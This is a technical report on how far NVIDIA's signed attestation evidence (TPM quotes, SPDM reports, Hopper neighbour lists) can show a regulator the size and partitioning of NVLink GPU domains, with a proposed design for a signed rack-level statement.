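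NVIDIA's *TPM*, a page in the manual for InfiniBand switches, describes the contents of PCR 4 in more detail. UEFI measures the bootloader Shim, Shim measures a second bootloader, GRUB, and GRUB measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. InfiniBand switches and NVLink switch trays both run NVOS, so the trays probably follow the same sequence, but the manual for NVLink switches doesn't confirm it.

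NVIDIA's *TPM Commands* page in the InfiniBand manual also describes how to export the TPM's event log, which lists the individual items behind each register. The log would let a verifier work out why a value had changed. The NVLink version of the page, dated November 2025, lists certificates and quotes for export but no event log.

The same NVLink page, NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, shows why a valid signature is not enough. Its example requests a quote of PCRs 1 and 2, neither of which has a published value, so someone who copied the command would get a correctly signed quote but have nothing from NVIDIA to compare it with. According to the page, an operator can also import its own certificate for an attestation key. That certificate is only as trustworthy as the operator, so a regulator should ask for NVIDIA's certificate instead.

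### Where the signed evidence ends

None of the measurements that NVIDIA publicly documents for the tray covers the software or records that determine the size of a partition.

The documented boot sequence ends with the kernel, and the TPM table has no entries for programs that start after it, including the NMX-Controller. NVIDIA packages the controller inside the NVOS image, so a hash of the whole image would cover the controller's original program files, but the table has no such hash. Even if it did, an administrator with root access could start other programs later, and the hash wouldn't reveal them.

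The controller's settings are also outside the measurements. They are in ordinary files on the tray, which an administrator can create, copy from another machine, install or delete, according to NVIDIA's *SDN*. The administrator changes partitions through commands in the same interface. The NVSwitch firmware measurement doesn't cover the resulting routes, because the subnet manager writes them to the switch chips after the firmware has started.

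The 64 measurements from each root of trust include no list of ports and no identifiers for GPUs. The closest entry is a "tray enumeration ID", which NVIDIA doesn't explain. The name suggests a number for the tray's position, which wouldn't show what is connected to the tray.

NVIDIA publishes the same expected values for every tray with the same firmware release, so the measurements those values cover can't depend on which GPUs are in a particular rack. A list of connected GPUs would have to be a device-specific measurement. The CoRIM leaves those out, so a verifier would need another way to check the list.

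NVOS can export a "topology" state file, which comes closer to what a regulator needs. An administrator can have the controller generate the file and copy it to another computer. But NVIDIA's documentation doesn't mention a signature on the file, and the administrator could edit it before sending it.

The signed reports give an indirect clue about capacity. Each root of trust includes a code for the component it protects, so reports from 18 different NVSwitch roots of trust are evidence of 18 genuine NVSwitch chips. In a standard GB200 rack, 18 of these chips connect 72 GPUs. But like GPU reports, these reports don't show whether the chips are connected to anything or whether the operator has more of them.

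### Identical measurements, different partitions

Two hypothetical GB200 racks, A and B, have leader switch trays that run the same firmware and NVOS release. Both start with the default partition of 72 GPUs. An administrator then divides rack B into partitions of 64 and 8 GPUs.

A regulator asks for reports from both leader trays. The firmware hashes match because the administrator didn't install any firmware. The TPM boot registers match because both trays started with the same code and settings. The reports differ in their serial numbers, nonces and signatures, but these don't depend on the partitions. Both trays pass every check, even though only rack A connects all 72 of its GPUs to each other over NVLink.

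This example is an inference from NVIDIA's documents, since NVIDIA hasn't published reports from before and after a partition change. NVIDIA's worked example of splitting a rack supports the inference well, because it includes no firmware update or switch tray restart.

The measurements also don't depend on the size of the physical domain. If the operator removed ten compute trays from rack B, the domain would shrink from 72 GPUs to 32, but the measurements would stay the same because the switch trays' firmware and boot code wouldn't change.

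### The NVLink 6 switch chip in Vera Rubin racks

In a GB200 tray, a separate component signs for each NVSwitch chip. The NVLink 6 switch chip, used in Vera Rubin racks, can also sign for itself. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the chip among devices that support SPDM attestation. The chip's signature gives a verifier evidence from the chip that carries the NVLink traffic. This should also make pairing a genuine root of trust with a switch chip that runs something else harder, although NVIDIA doesn't make that claim.

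NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists 51 entries. The 19 in use cover firmware hashes and version numbers, firmware and hardware configuration, debug tokens, and identifiers for the type of device. Two of these 19 should match firmware hashes in the chip's own certificates, which gives a verifier a second check on the same code. The other 32 are reserved and currently contain a fixed filler value.

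The chip signs four hashes of firmware configuration and one of hardware configuration. NVIDIA publishes expected values for all five, so they shouldn't vary with the GPUs in a rack. The chip also signs a hash of "instance-based hardware configuration", which has no published value and may differ from chip to chip. NVIDIA doesn't explain what goes into it. Even if it did reflect the chip's connections, a verifier couldn't recover a list of GPUs from the hash. Someone would have to supply the list separately, along with the exact method for computing the hash.

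Vera Rubin switch trays also have their own branch in NVIDIA's public certificate list, *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*. A certificate from that branch would show a verifier that the key belongs to a Vera Rubin switch tray rather than, for example, a network card. The list doesn't show which of the tray's keys the branch covers.

NVIDIA may describe more signed data in documents it doesn't publish. Its NVLink switch manual refers readers to a Vera Rubin switch manual, a technical overview and a firmware guide, but gives only internal document numbers for them. The public lists include no port or partition data, which is good evidence that the documented interface doesn't sign any, but this can't rule out an undocumented interface that does.

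In the abstract of a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) called it a "challenge" to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. They also listed the problem of binding separate components together so that an attacker can't relay or substitute their reports. Even a direct firmware report from each switch chip doesn't solve that problem.

### Access through the operator's network

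To send a nonce to a switch tray, an outsider needs a login for Redfish or NVUE and, normally, access to the operator's management network. The management controller has a dedicated Ethernet port for that network, and NVUE uses two others connected to the tray's CPU. Only NVUE provides TPM quotes, so a regulator with access to the management controller alone would get reports from five of the tray's six signers.

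The operator could run the requests for the regulator, which would send 54 nonces for a rack and get back 54 signed reports. The signatures would stop the operator from editing a report, but the operator could still leave out a tray, blame a missing report on a fault, or send a request to a different tray from the one the regulator meant.

Giving the regulator its own login would reduce this dependence, but operators would have reason to refuse. In NVIDIA's examples, the administrator account that requests a TPM quote can also create and delete partitions, so a regulator using it could interrupt customers' jobs by mistake. An account limited to attestation would be safer for both sides. The attestation pages state that a login is needed but don't specify the minimum access it requires.

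Even with a login, the regulator would be connecting through a network the operator controls, where an address doesn't prove which physical tray is responding. As a precaution, the regulator could visit the rack when it is installed and record each signer's certificate and serial number. It could then match later reports to those trays, as long as the operator hadn't moved them.

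## How GPUs and switches name each other in signed reports

The reports that a GB200 switch tray signs don't include what its ports connect to. Some of this information can appear in signed reports from older NVIDIA servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, which belong to the Hopper generation before Blackwell. In a security setting called Protected PCIe mode, a GPU's report can list the switch chips it is linked to, and a switch chip's report can list its GPUs.

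This is the closest documented precedent for signed evidence of an NVLink domain's size, but NVIDIA designed the mode to protect customers' data and doesn't present it as a way to count GPUs.

### Why Protected PCIe mode attests the switches

Protected PCIe mode is a form of confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a workload's data from the machine's operator and attestation to prove that this protection is active. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the rest of the server. The GPU can't read that memory directly. Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices, and passes through a shared area of memory that holds only encrypted data (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

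In the usual design, NVLink and the NVSwitch chips are outside the trust boundary, meaning the design must stay safe even if an attacker controls them. A GPU must therefore encrypt everything it sends over NVLink, and the receiving GPU must decrypt it. A component called the copy engine does this work on these GPUs. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, the manual for the software that checks the mode, warns that sending data through the copy engine adds delay and can slow some workloads.

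Protected PCIe mode avoids the delay by leaving NVLink traffic in plain text and encrypting only the PCIe connection. A switch chip with altered firmware could then copy or change the data, so the customer needs evidence about the switches' firmware. NVIDIA announced in a single release that it had removed NVLink encryption and extended attestation from the GPUs to the switches.

According to the release notes for its confidential computing software, NVIDIA (2025) supports Protected PCIe mode only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. In this mode, all 12 devices must go to one virtual machine, so an operator can't give four GPUs to one customer and four to another. The only other supported choice on such a server is the ordinary confidential mode, in which each virtual machine gets a single GPU and GPUs can't exchange data directly.

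### From device reports to the topology check

Suppose a customer rents one of these servers and wants to check it before loading a secret model. The customer runs NVIDIA's verifier tool, which works through these steps:

1. The customer chooses local checking, which runs on the server itself, or remote checking, which uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
2. The tool counts the GPUs and switch chips and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing.
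3. The tool collects a signed report from every GPU.
4. The local or remote checker examines the certificates, signatures, nonces and measurements in those reports.
5. If the GPUs pass, the tool does the same for the switch chips.
6. If the switch chips pass, the tool runs a topology check, which compares the connections between the devices with the expected configuration.
7. The tool sets the GPUs to a "ready" state and prints the results.

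NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows the output of a successful run of the attestation tool. The tool finds eight GPUs and four switch chips, generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and prints "SUCCESS" next to five stages, ending with the topology check. Anyone could type the same text, so a regulator would need the signed reports behind it.

With remote checking, NVIDIA's service checks the individual devices, but the tool on the customer's machine still runs the topology check. A regulator that doesn't trust that machine would have to compare the connections itself.

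Newer versions of the tool make this easier because they accept saved reports. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how the user can supply a file where the tool would otherwise query the devices, and NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* gives a command that takes a file of GPU reports, a file of switch reports and a single nonce. A regulator could choose the nonce, have the customer collect the reports, and examine the files on its own computer. The regulator might need to adapt the tool, since the documented sequence starts by looking for GPUs and switches in the local machine.

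The driver refuses to run workloads until something sets the "ready" state, but according to the release notes, a user can also set it by hand. This requirement is enough for customers who run the check for their own protection, but it wouldn't stop a company from skipping the check and using the GPUs anyway.

### The two neighbour lists

The checker reports its results as claims, each with a name and a value. Most of them cover the same things as the checks on a switch tray, but three are about connections. The first is in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, and the other two are in its *nvSwitch Claims*.

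| Claim | Whose report | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` | GPU | Identifiers for the switch chips linked to this GPU |
| `x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis` | Switch chip | Identifiers for the GPUs linked to this switch chip |
| `x-nvidia-switch-pdi` | Switch chip | This switch chip's own identifier |

A PDI, which NVIDIA expands as "physical data interface", seems to identify a whole device, although the name sounds like a port. A switch chip has many ports but only one PDI of its own.

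Each neighbour list contains a device's identifier only once, even if several links lead to that device. An H100, for example, has 18 NVLink connections spread over four switch chips, but each chip should appear only once in the GPU's list. The lists therefore show which devices are joined but not how many links join them. A single broken link would probably leave both the GPU's list and the switch's list unchanged.

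The GPU's list of switches comes from the report it signs. NVIDIA's verifier code reads the switch identifiers from the report's "opaque data", a field that the SPDM standard leaves for the manufacturer to define. The signature covers this field as well as the measurements, so an operator who edited the list would invalidate the signature.

NVIDIA's descriptions of the claims don't make clear how a device obtains its neighbours' identifiers. If the hardware reads them over the link, someone would have to compromise a device to falsify its list. If the driver or Fabric Manager supplies them, whoever controls that software might be able to supply false ones, which the device would then sign. A regulator would need to know which method is used before relying on the lists.

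The claims are also easy to miss. NVIDIA marks all three as optional and includes them only in version 3.0 of the claims format. The Python verifier's manual gives the default as version 2.0, which has no neighbour lists. A regulator that asked for "the claims" could therefore receive a complete and valid set with nothing about connections. In NVIDIA's example, the topology check succeeds even though the command doesn't ask for version 3.0, so the tool probably takes the lists straight from the device reports.

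A switch chip's report includes its own PDI, which a verifier can look for in the GPUs' lists. The GPU claims don't include the GPU's own PDI, so the verifier has no PDI from the GPU to look for in the switches' lists. The GPU claims do include a "Universal Entity Id", but NVIDIA doesn't state whether it corresponds to the PDI.

### A rule for eight GPUs and four switch chips

NVIDIA says the topology check is meant to ensure that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration", but its documentation doesn't state the exact rule. The rule below is an inference from what the two lists would allow, and NVIDIA's code may check less. The tool is open source, so a regulator should read the code of the version it plans to use.

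Call the GPUs 1 to 8 and the switch chips A to D. A full check could require that:

1. eight different GPUs and four different switch chips return valid reports
2. every GPU's list contains exactly A, B, C and D, and these match the switch chips' own identifiers
3. all four switch chips list the same eight GPU identifiers.

Eight GPUs and four switch chips form 32 GPU-switch pairs. Each pair should appear in two reports, one from the GPU and one from the switch, so the verifier has 64 entries to compare.

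When the conditions hold, the verifier doesn't need the GPU's missing identifier. Under the first two conditions, eight different GPUs each report a link to switch chip A. If every link appears at both ends, A's list must include all eight. Under the third condition, the list has exactly eight entries, so it can't include a ninth GPU. The eight GPUs that signed reports must therefore be the eight on A's list, even though the verifier can't tell which entry belongs to which GPU.

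Ordinary GPU reports give only a minimum for the number of GPUs joined together. The switch chips' lists also give a maximum, because here the lists show that all eight GPUs connect to the same four switch chips and that no other GPUs do. If an operator instead presented four GPUs from one server and four from another, the GPUs' lists would include eight different switch chips in total.

The maximum holds only for GPUs that connect directly to the switch chips. None of the three claims lists links between switch chips. NVIDIA doesn't support such links in Protected PCIe mode, but the paired GB200 racks have them, so lists from either rack alone would show only half the GPUs in the domain.

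### A missing GPU and a substituted switch

The rule's result depends on what is wrong with the server. These cases are worked out from the inferred rule and don't come from tests by NVIDIA.

| Case | Valid GPU reports | GPUs in each switch chip's list | Do the reports agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete server | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| GPU 8 removed | 7 | 7 | Yes, but with one GPU fewer than expected |
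| GPU 8 connected but not reporting | 7 | 8 | No |
| Another server's switch report submitted in place of D's | 8 | 8, but one list has different GPUs | No |
| Switch chip D replaced with a genuine spare | 8 | 8 | Yes, with a new switch identifier |

If someone takes GPU 8 out of the server, the remaining reports still all agree. They list 28 GPU-switch pairs instead of 32, and both the GPU and the switch report each pair. A tool can detect the change only by comparing the reports with an expected number of GPUs. A tool that always expects eight would fail the server, while one that counts the GPUs at the start of the run would pass it. For a regulator, the lists would be accurate either way, since the server has seven GPUs.

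A missing report from GPU 8 is more suspicious if the GPU is still connected. The other seven GPUs would return valid reports, but all four switch chips would list eight GPUs. The regulator would know that one more GPU is on the fabric, but not which of the eight identifiers belongs to it, because a GPU's claims don't include its own PDI.

A report can also be missing for an innocent reason. According to NVIDIA's release notes, server firmware version 1.6.0 made GPUs and switch chips more likely to lose their PCIe connection after a power cycle, and only a reboot would restore it. A GPU in that state couldn't return a report to the virtual machine, but it would still be wired to the switches and might still be on their lists. The sensible response to a mismatch is to reboot the server and request the reports again with a new nonce.

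Suppose the operator wants to hide switch chip D, perhaps because its firmware is out of date, and replaces its report with one from chip X in another server. X is genuine, and its report passes every check when examined alone. But all eight GPUs list D, which has no report, and none lists X. X's report also lists eight GPUs from its own server. Without the neighbour lists, the regulator would have four valid switch reports and no reason to object.

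A technician might also replace D with a genuine spare, E. After the server restarts, the GPUs' reports should list A, B, C and E. The check should then pass, which is the right result because the domain still has eight GPUs. If the regulator had saved the original identifiers, it would notice the new one and could ask for the repair record.

### Limits of the Hopper precedent

The check is tied to one hardware generation. NVIDIA's attestation guide requires an LS10 switch chip, used in Hopper servers, and a driver that supports Protected PCIe mode. The check also runs inside one server, where one virtual machine can query all 12 devices. A 72-GPU version would have to combine reports from the 27 separate computers in an NVL72.

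The claims contain no information about partitions. The mode doesn't need any, because a single customer gets the whole server. On a shared rack, even a perfect set of neighbour lists would presumably not show the partitions, because dividing the rack doesn't change its links.

NVIDIA's policy files set the conditions that the claims have to meet. These files are built into the tool, and users can't configure them. A regulator that wanted to approve a server with seven GPUs, or to require four particular switch chips, would therefore need its own software, although it could use the same signed reports.

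Hopper servers have one advantage over an NVL72 for customers who distrust their cloud provider, which is that the customer seems to control Fabric Manager, the software that sets the routes. The verifier's manual lists Fabric Manager among the software that must be installed with the verifier. The switch chips go to the same virtual machine as the GPUs, and the operator has no access to that virtual machine. This doesn't help a regulator when the operator and the customer are the same company.

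Companies that train large models also have good reasons to leave the mode off. According to the release notes, it is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly to and from GPU memory. Training across many servers commonly relies on this for fast traffic on the scale-out network. The mode also disables NVIDIA's profiling tools and the functions for sending data to several GPUs at once. The big training clusters a regulator would most want to examine are therefore among the least likely to use the mode.

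### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

NVIDIA brought back NVLink encryption with Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode called multi-GPU passthrough (MPT), which gives up to eight Blackwell GPUs to one confidential virtual machine and encrypts the traffic between them.

| Mode | GPUs per virtual machine | NVLink traffic | Does the customer have to trust the switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
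| Single-GPU (Hopper and Blackwell) | 1 | None | No |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | Plain text | Yes |
| MPT (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Probably not with its data |

The last entry in the table is an inference. The encryption that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for data leaving a GPU attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect changes. If NVLink traffic has the same protection, a compromised switch chip could block messages but couldn't read them or alter them unnoticed. The switches would then be back outside the trust boundary, so the customer would no longer need to attest them.

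The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, last revised in August 2025, says NVIDIA already supports the multi-GPU mode on both generations. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list support for only the single-GPU mode on Blackwell, and they call the limit of one GPU per virtual machine temporary. The white paper explains how the multi-GPU mode should work, but the release notes are the better guide to what customers could run at the time.

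Google Cloud's formats for receiving evidence from NVIDIA hardware suggest that MPT does not use switch reports. *Class NvidiaAttestation (0.9.0)* has a separate format for each of the three modes and accepts only one at a time. Google Cloud also defines a record for a switch chip, with the chip's identifier, certificates and signed report. But the MPT format, *Google::Cloud::ConfidentialComputing::V1::NvidiaAttestation::MultiGpuSecurePassthroughAttestation*, takes a list of GPU reports and appears to have no place for switch reports.

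The other is a support thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, zjeff's *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*. According to a reply, Hopper's Protected PCIe mode and Blackwell's MPT differ in whether Fabric Manager runs on the host, which the operator controls, or in the customer's virtual machine. Hopper runs it in the virtual machine, so Blackwell presumably runs it on the host. That would make sense if the customer no longer had to trust the switches or the software that configures them. A forum reply is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits Google's formats.

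NVIDIA doesn't document whether reports on Blackwell still include the neighbour lists. If nobody collects reports from the switch chips, the evidence won't include the switches' lists of GPUs. It could still include the GPUs' lists of switches, because NVIDIA's page on GPU claims doesn't limit them to Protected PCIe mode and describes the neighbour list as optional. But another entry on that page still gives the accepted GPU designs as Ampere and its successor, Hopper, so the page is a poor guide to Blackwell.

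The GPUs' lists would be much less useful on their own. Suppose again that GPU 8 is connected but its report is missing. The other seven GPUs all list the same four switch chips, but nothing in their reports shows that an eighth GPU is connected. A regulator could still work out which of the reporting GPUs share a fabric, but would have only a minimum for the number of GPUs it joins. If a change that protects customers better left only these lists, it would remove the evidence a regulator most needs.

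GPUs that exchange encrypted data need to agree on keys, so each GPU or its driver must keep some record of the others it shares keys with. Signed reports might eventually include a list of those GPUs, though NVIDIA documents no such list. It would show which GPUs can read each other's messages, which is closer to a partition than to a list of cables.

The Blackwell mode doesn't cover the GB200 NVL72. It supports at most eight GPUs and, according to the white paper, needs an Intel or AMD CPU with the right security features, while the GB200 uses NVIDIA's Grace CPU. NVIDIA documents no neighbour lists for these racks.

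### Rack-scale confidential computing on Vera Rubin

NVIDIA markets the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack-scale platform for confidential computing, with protection that extends across the rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections. This claim is about keeping data secret. It doesn't commit NVIDIA to providing a signed count of GPUs, and a customer could have full protection without one.

For example, a customer that rents 64 of the 72 GPUs needs to know that those 64 are genuine and that nobody else can read its data. If the links are encrypted, it wouldn't need to know about the other eight, but a regulator checking the size of the domain would. Even a complete rack-scale system built for customers might therefore produce evidence about each customer's GPUs and leave out the total number of GPUs.

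According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, attestation on the NVLink 6 switch chip follows version 1.1 of the SPDM standard. The chip's published list of measurements includes no GPUs or ports.

Hopper shows why that list may be incomplete. A Hopper GPU puts its neighbour list in the opaque data field rather than among its measurements, so someone reading only a table of measurements would miss it. SPDM 1.1 allows the same kind of field in a report from an NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA could add neighbour lists there without waiting for a new standard, and it may already have done so without documenting it.

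The June 2026 talk by Gilson and Nertney, who also worked on the Hopper and Blackwell white paper, is the clearest public sign that NVIDIA's engineers are working on how to bind a rack's components into one trusted system. Hopper's neighbour lists deal with part of this problem, because a report from the wrong switch chip conflicts with the GPUs' lists. But that check covers 12 devices in one server. A Vera Rubin rack has 108 GPUs and switch chips in total, and no single customer machine has direct access to all of them. Someone has to collect the reports from many computers and show that they describe the same rack at the same time.

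The talk's abstract defines no report format, so a regulator can't learn from it what a rack could sign. None of NVIDIA's documented GPU and switch claims covers a whole rack, a partition or a total number of GPUs either. An operator with a Vera Rubin rack could request a full signed report from one of its switch chips and check the opaque data for identifiers. Comparing any identifiers with the rack's own list of GPUs would show whether they belong to the chip's neighbours.

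## What a signed statement of domain size and partitioning would need

NVIDIA documents no signed statement of how many GPUs an NVLink domain joins or how an operator has divided them. The design below combines the NMX-Controller's records, the signed reports from individual devices, and the neighbour lists from Hopper servers, all of which NVIDIA does document. NVIDIA has not proposed this design, and it would need changes to NVIDIA's firmware and software.

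### The unsigned version that clouds already provide

NVIDIA rents GPU capacity from other companies' clouds, so it also needs information about racks that somebody else runs. Its requirements for these clouds include one interface that returns the identifier of each compute tray's NVLink domain and another that returns the number of GPUs in each tray. A customer can then add up the GPUs in each domain. According to NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*, this information is meant to help schedule and place jobs that run on several machines.

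NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* adds a requirement for clouds that build GB300 racks for companies serving AI models to users: they must keep an inventory of every GPU. The inventory must record each GPU's NVLink domain, an identifier for its switch fabric and the state of the fabric manager. The cloud must also label each compute tray with the domain and fabric identifiers, and the customer's scheduler can read these labels.

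Neither set of requirements includes a signature on this information. The GB300 requirements make the inventory mandatory but only recommend hardware attestation before a tray joins a production cluster. The general requirements make firmware attestation mandatory, but a tray's firmware doesn't show which GPUs the tray is connected to. An operator who edited the inventory would break a contract without failing any signature check.

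The count also depends on what the customer can see. If a customer rents 16 of the 18 compute trays in an NVL72, the interface would return 16 trays with the same domain identifier, and the customer would count 64 GPUs. The other eight would presumably not appear, because NVIDIA requires clouds to keep tenants from observing each other. The interface doesn't have to report partitions, and a "switch" in its replies can be a logical group rather than a physical device.

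### Contents of the statement

A signed version would have to cover the following:

| Content | Form in the statement | Closest thing NVIDIA documents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain identifier | A hash of the sorted list of switch-chip identities | The controller's domain UUID | A basis in hardware, since the UUID is a setting |
| GPU identities | One identifier per GPU, tied to its signing key | GPU certificates and the controller's GPU list | A documented match between the two |
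| Switch identities | One identifier per switch chip, tied to its signing key | Root-of-trust certificates and the controller's switch list | A documented match between the two |
| Links | The device and port at the far end of every port | The controller's port entries | Signatures from the devices at both ends |
| Partitions | One number per GPU, or zero for none | The controller's partition table | A signature |
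| Time | The verifier's nonce and a deadline for replies | A nonce in each device's report | One nonce for the whole rack |

The domain identifier is a hash of the switch chips' identities, because an operator could give two racks the same UUID or give one rack a new UUID every week. The hash would change only when a technician replaced a chip, and the verifier would then need a repair record to connect the old identifier to the new one.

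The verifier doesn't need to trust the operator's clock, because it records when it sends the nonce and when the last report arrives. A GB200 or GB300 rack would send 90 reports, one from each GPU and switch chip. If all 90 arrive within ten minutes and include the nonce, every device signed its report during those ten minutes. A short deadline also leaves the operator less time to move a tray between racks and have it counted twice.

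### Counting GPUs from both ends of each link

The rack can be modelled as a graph with GPUs on one side, switch chips on the other, and a line for each NVLink connection. Each device would sign a list of all its ports, identifying the device and port at the other end of each connection and marking any empty ports. Hopper's neighbour lists would need more detail because they have no port numbers and include each neighbour only once.

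The verifier could then count the GPUs as follows:

1. Check the certificate, signature, nonce and measurements in every report, and keep one report per device.
2. Compare the two ends of each link. If port *p* of a GPU lists port *q* of a switch chip, look up port *q* in the switch chip's report. Accept the link only if that entry lists port *p* of the same GPU.
3. Set aside every entry that has no match.
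4. Start from any switch chip and follow the accepted links to GPUs, then from those GPUs to other switch chips, until no new devices appear. These devices form a connected component.
5. Count the GPUs in the component.
6. If none of its devices has an unmatched entry, report the count as the size of the domain. Otherwise, report it as a minimum and list the devices that appear in other devices' reports but sent none of their own.

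Requiring both ends to agree means that one faulty device can't add a GPU to the count by itself. In a full NVL72, each of the 72 GPUs signs 18 entries and each of the 18 switch chips signs 72:

72 × 18 + 18 × 72 = 2,592 signed entries

Each link accounts for two entries, so the verifier accepts 1,296 links. Every switch chip connects directly to all 72 GPUs, which also connect to the other 17 chips.

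The same algorithm gives these results for other cases:

| Case | Reports received | Signed entries | Links accepted | Unmatched entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rack | 72 GPUs, 18 chips | 2,592 | 1,296 | 0 | 72 GPUs |
| One 4-GPU tray removed | 68 GPUs, 18 chips | 2,448 | 1,224 | 0 | 68 GPUs |
| One tray connected but not reporting | 68 GPUs, 18 chips | 2,520 | 1,224 | 72 | At least 68 GPUs, with 4 more listed |
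| Two declared domains of 36, all devices reporting | 72 GPUs, 18 chips | 2,592 | 1,296 | 0 | One domain of 72 GPUs |
| Only one declared domain's GPUs reporting | 36 GPUs, 18 chips | 1,944 | 648 | 648 | At least 36 GPUs, with 36 more listed |

The entries exclude empty ports. When a technician removes a tray of four GPUs, 72 links disappear and each switch chip marks four ports as empty. The remaining entries still match, so 68 GPUs is the correct domain size and not a sign of cheating. If the tray stays connected but sends no reports, the switch chips still list its four GPUs. The verifier can then conclude that the domain has at most 72 GPUs, because every link from those four ends at a switch chip that has reported all its ports.

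A missing report from a switch chip can leave more uncertainty. If 72 GPUs each list a link to the chip, their reports account for all 72 of its ports. If only 36 do, the other 36 ports could lead to unreported GPUs.

In the cases with two declared domains, the operator lists GPUs 1 to 36 as one domain and GPUs 37 to 72 as another. The operator may have confused partitions with domains, or may want to stay below a legal threshold. Either way, every switch chip has links to both groups, so the algorithm finds one component with 72 GPUs. Two separate domains would produce two components with no switch chip in common.

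The paired GB200 racks also have links between switch chips, so the graph no longer has just two sides. The algorithm still works if the chips list each other and the verifier follows those links too. If all the front ports are in use, the pair has 1,296 links to GPUs and 648 between switch chips, which makes 3,888 signed entries counting both ends of each link. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the controller already labels ports by whether they face a GPU or another switch. It also labels internal management ports, which a verifier would leave out.

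### Combining 90 reports into one statement

The verifier could accept 90 separate reports, but *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes one signed statement for a server with many devices. Its authors work at Microsoft and NVIDIA. The September draft is an individual submission, so the IETF hasn't adopted it as a standard.

Sun and colleagues start from the same problem as a regulator with a rack. They point out that a verifier currently has to send a request to each device and reconstruct the system from the separate replies. Their design works like this:

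1. The verifier sends a fresh 32-byte nonce.
2. Collection software gets a signed report from each device, using that nonce.
3. The software gives each report a label, such as `env.gpu.0`, and computes a hash of it.
4. A lead device, such as the server's root of trust, signs the nonce, its own measurements and the list of labels and hashes.
5. The verifier receives this signed list and all the original reports, and checks the signatures on both.

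The collection software can be under the operator's control, because it can't forge a device's signature or change a report without changing its hash. The shared nonce also prevents the software from combining a new list with old device reports. For an NVL72, the signed list would contain 90 hashes of 48 bytes each, or 4,320 bytes before labels, which is much smaller than the full reports.

The lead device's signature doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the software could leave a GPU out of both the list and the reports and the signature would still be valid. Sun and colleagues would detect the omission by comparing the list with a trusted record of the devices that should be present. For a rack, that record might come from a published design, such as Cisco's reference architecture for GB300 racks, but a rack with one tray out for repair would fail the check.

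Neighbour lists would make the verifier less dependent on that record, because the switch chips would still list any connected GPU that the software left out. The composite format and the link check would therefore work well together, although the draft doesn't include neighbour lists. It also doesn't try to prove where a device is or to stop an operator from relaying requests to a device elsewhere.

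Two practical problems would remain in a rack. First, NVIDIA doesn't document any of the rack's 27 computers as a lead device for attestation. The switch tray that runs the controller is a natural choice, but its operator can have root access, so the signing key would have to be in a separate component that the operator can't control. Second, the NVLink 6 switch chip uses an old version of the device protocol, SPDM 1.1, in which the signature on a device's measurements doesn't cover the protocol settings the two sides agreed on. Sun and colleagues tell verifiers that need this protection to require version 1.2 or later.

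Related standards work is at an early stage. The IETF's *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (2026) is no longer an active draft, and its material has moved to a working group's wiki. *Remote Attestation MultiVerifier* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ways for several verifiers to assess one complex system together, which could help if different companies had to check different devices in the same rack. In their June talk, Nertney and Gilson also listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy among the problems NVIDIA had met.

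### Three sources of evidence for partitions

The link check can't show partitions, because partitioning leaves the links unchanged. The controller has a table of partitions, the switch chips have the routes that result from it, and each GPU has a clique ID. NVIDIA could include any of these in a signed report.

| Signer | What NVIDIA would have to change | What the signature would miss |
|---|---|---|
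| NMX-Controller | Measure the program and its settings, protect a signing key, add a nonce and signature to replies, and restrict root access | Differences between the table and the settings in the hardware |
| Switch chips | Have the firmware report its routes in a documented format and include them in signed reports | Restrictions on the GPU side, and the names and numbers of partitions |
| GPUs | Add the clique ID and cluster UUID to signed reports | GPUs that don't report, and changes since the last reset |

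A signed controller table would probably be the quickest to build because it might need only software changes. One reply would cover the whole domain, including GPUs outside any partition. The switch tray would measure the controller program before starting it, and a protected component would sign the table only if the program matched an approved version.

The main weakness is the operator's root access, which allows changes that a measurement at start-up doesn't cover. NVIDIA would have to prevent administrators from changing the running controller, or have the tray measure any other code they start. The controller's settings also differ from rack to rack, so NVIDIA couldn't publish one expected hash for them, and the verifier would need to read the actual settings.

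Signed routes from the switch chips would be closer to what the hardware does. NVIDIA doesn't document the format of these routes, but the firmware could summarise them as a grid with a row and a column for each of the chip's 72 ports. Each cell would show whether the chip forwards traffic from one port to another. At one bit per cell, the 5,184 cells would take up 648 bytes.

The verifier would need the grid from all 18 switch chips, because a sample could miss one that still connects the partitions. Suppose an operator declares partitions of 64 and eight GPUs, and 17 chips block traffic between them while one still forwards it. A GPU could send 50 GB/s to the other partition through that chip. That is one-eighteenth of its NVLink bandwidth, but as fast as a GB200's connection to the scale-out network.

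The grids could also make a partition look too large by overstating which GPUs can communicate. A GPU needs a memory address as well as a route, and the grids wouldn't show whether it has the address. For a regulator, this error is safer than making a partition look too small.

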